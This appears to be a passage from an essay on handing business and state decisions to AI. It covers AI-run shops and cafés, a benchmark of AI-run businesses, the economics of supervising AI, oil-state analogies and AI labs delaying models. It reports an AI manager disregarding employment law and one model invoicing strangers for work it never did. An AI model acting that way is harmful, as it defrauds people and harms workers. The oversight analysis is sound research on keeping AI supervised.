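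After five months, the shop had just over 60,000 dollars left and had taken in about 20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that it was "down $62,000" after four months, but that figure may be the money left rather than the money lost. The shop's real costs were probably higher than the account shows. On etailment's figures, it spent about 60,000 dollars. Rent would have taken 37,500 of that, and the AI cost another 20,000. That would leave 2,500 for stock and three employees' wages, so Andon Labs must have paid some bills separately.

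Luna charged 48 dollars for a book that normally sells for 25. It also approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff, so the shop had to close. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. One employee told The New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

The Stockholm café has done no better. Its AI manager, Mona, started with 21,000 dollars and spent over 16,000 in about a month while taking 5,700 in sales (Landymore, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, 2026). Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves. Andon Labs later moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but by then the AI had stopped ordering fresh food to avoid waste, and customers who wanted lunch walked out (Kenh14, *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, 2026). By November the café made fewer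 than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, 2026).

The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, compared three of the strongest models of late 2026. Each started five businesses with 1,000 dollars apiece and ran them for 77 hours without human help. The table uses results from Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

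| Model | Sales | Revenue, dollars | Average loss per business, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | 698 | 203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | 128 | 256 |

Astra came first because it spent little on advertising and turned customers away. Fable sold the most, but its funeral programme business lost 503 dollars, about half of Fable's total loss. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same costs, its revenue would have been about 1,640 dollars and its five businesses together would have lost about 70 dollars. These figures exclude the cost of running the AI. Most businesses that people start also lose money in their first three days, so the trial is weak evidence of how these businesses would have done after a year.

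An earlier trial had worse results. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received 300 dollars and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing, and one had invoiced strangers 12,431 dollars for work it had not done. In a Princeton University simulation of 500 virtual days, only three models finished with more than their starting capital, and a simple set of fixed rules beat nearly all the models, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*.

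An owner who wanted only profit would not yet have replaced a competent manager with any of these systems. Cost may soon stop being an obstacle. Luna's AI bill is about 48,000 dollars a year, close to the wage of the worker in the first section's example. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the same annual use would cost about 3,700 dollars after one year. The quality of the decisions matters more, and it has improved unevenly. In every trial, people kept legal ownership and could close the business at any time.

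### Why careful watching gets more expensive

As machines make better decisions, firms have more reason to let them work unsupervised and more trouble getting people to watch them. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school showed that careful oversight becomes prohibitively expensive as AI grows more reliable, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose an employee reviews documents that an AI system has written. A careful check takes effort that the employee values at 1 dollar and catches every error, while approving a document unread takes no effort and catches none. The firm cannot see whether the employee checks, so it pays a fixed amount for each document that turns out to be correct. If one document in 100 contains an error, an employee who approves everything unread is still paid 99 times out of 100. Checking raises the chance of being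 paid by one percentage point, so it is worth the effort only if the payment is at least 100 dollars.

| AI errors | Checks needed to catch one error | Value of that effort, dollars | Pay needed per document, dollars | Total pay per error caught, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

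As errors become rarer, each one therefore takes more checks to find, and the employee needs a larger reward to do each check properly.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that under any scheme based only on whether the finished work is correct, the required pay grows without limit as errors become rarer. For simple schemes like this one, it grows at least in proportion to the rarity of errors. For more elaborate schemes, the minimum they proved grows far more slowly. When errors fall from one in 10 to one in 1,000, the first minimum rises 100-fold and the second only threefold, if the employee does not mind risk. The cost of oversight therefore depends a good deal on how well a firm can design the pay.

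A firm could pay only for errors that the employee corrects. If one document in 1,000 has an error, a prize of 1,000 dollars for each correction would cost the firm 1 dollar a document on average. But the employee might work for days without earning anything, and the firm would have to confirm that each correction was real.

Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors. If the firm put a known mistake in 5% of the documents and paid 20 dollars for each one found, careful checking would again be worth 1 dollar a document, however reliable the AI was. Employees must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, and the firm has to know the right answer in advance. The method is practical for labelling photographs, but much less so for deciding whether to open a factory.

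Even with planted errors, finding one real mistake in 1,000 documents takes about 1,000 checks. At about a dollar per check, this is worth paying for only if a mistake costs the firm more than about 1,000 dollars. A misread medical scan may cost far more than that, unlike a mislabelled shop photograph. A firm has more reason to keep checking if the law makes it compensate the people it harms.

*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Knowledge at Wharton's summary of research by Bastani and Cachon, lists three options for firms that find checking AI too expensive. They can delay adopting the AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or rely entirely on AI and accept occasional failures. The first two will be harder to justify for a firm whose competitors move faster.

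Firms could also use people only where AI predictions are uncertain. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy was to let AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's predictions. Showing people those predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

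That policy may work well for some years and then weaken, because people lose skills they do not use. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models staff who learn from working on cases that the AI gets wrong and lose skill when they leave cases to the AI. If one such lesson builds as much skill as one delegated case erodes, staff would have to work through 91% of cases themselves to keep their skill constant when the AI fails in 10% of cases, and 99% when it fails in 1%. The paper concludes that radiologists would have to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from AI. A hospital would then save little by buying the AI, but if its radiologists read fewer scans themselves, it might eventually have nobody who could take over from the AI.

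Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough for AI agents. They studied how scientists supervise agents, and they distinguish between auditing the results afterwards, monitoring the work as it happens and steering it. Each takes time that a firm trying to cut costs would prefer to save.

### States that need their citizens less

Governments have also let software decide alone. From 2016 Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare payments with tax records and demanded money back, often without an official looking at the case. It assumed people had earned the same amount every fortnight, so it billed many who owed nothing. After legal challenges, the government repaid hundreds of thousands of debts. The software did simple arithmetic. Citizens eventually stopped it because courts and voters had power over the government.

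Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt that citizens would keep this power if the state no longer needed them. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they argue that companies and governments that get their income from AI would lose the incentive to invest in people, much as some oil-rich states neglect their citizens. At present, governments still depend on workers. In the US, payroll taxes and individual income tax provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so ruining workers would also ruin the government's finances.

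Oil states are the closest available test. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He found some support for three explanations: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for police and armies, and it brings wealth without the education and specialised jobs that help people organise.

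Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that also affect democracy, such as a history of weak institutions. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, some from as early as 1800. They found that becoming more dependent on oil or minerals did not make countries less democratic, and some of their results suggested it made them more democratic.

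Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign-owned oil fields. Before that, most of the profit had gone abroad. If they are right, a resource weakens democracy when the government itself collects the income, and a study that averages over two centuries will miss the effect. The dispute is unsettled, but the reply fits Drago and Laine's argument better than a simple link between oil and dictatorship does.

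The evidence from oil may exaggerate the danger AI poses to established democracies in the near future and understate it later. Oil usually enriched countries that were not yet secure democracies, whereas much of the income from AI will go to countries that have been democratic for generations. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. But an oil state needs people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and AI could eventually do some of that work too.

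Who has influence over a government also depends on who collects the income it taxes. A general strike can bankrupt a government that raises 80 of every 100 dollars from taxing wages. If it raises those 80 dollars from five technology companies instead, it can survive the strike but has to keep the companies content. Citizens would then have lost influence mainly to the companies' owners, and machines would gain it only if the owners had also stopped making the decisions.

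### Companies that held back

AI companies face the strongest pressure to delegate, since AI that does research could help them overtake their rivals. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). It also paused the general release of new advanced models and said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to develop its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The 14-day rule limits how soon the company lets machines take over its own research.

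WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead. Anthropic could accept the delay because it had a lead, and a company that was already behind would find that harder.

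Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company first sold them to the public. This is weak evidence that investors welcomed the decision, because the stock joined a major index on the same day and index funds had to buy it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The blog also points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, and that nobody outside the company can check when training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic continued to release products as usual, including two new models three weeks before the announcement.

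Anthropic probably gave up more in an earlier decision. Amodei said that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Managers at both companies decided to stop, at least for a while, despite intense competition. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it does not, and that by racing it encourages others to race.

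In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies pointed to the same limit, signing a letter that said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, voluntary agreements fail for a similar reason, because each firm gains by breaking them.

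*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a model, developed at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of whether two competitors, such as rival states, will race or pause. The outcome depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Both may pause or both may race. They may also both want to pause but distrust each other, or the leader may pause while the other tries to catch up. President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The more a country believes that the winner takes everything, the less room there is for an agreement.

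Governments have accepted limits before when they could check one another's compliance. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited its members from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect the explosions from far away. It allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect. From outside, a data centre that is training a new AI model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions, so enforcing a limit on how far AI may develop its own successors would require inspectors inside the companies. Amodei has called for evaluators with the same access as employees.
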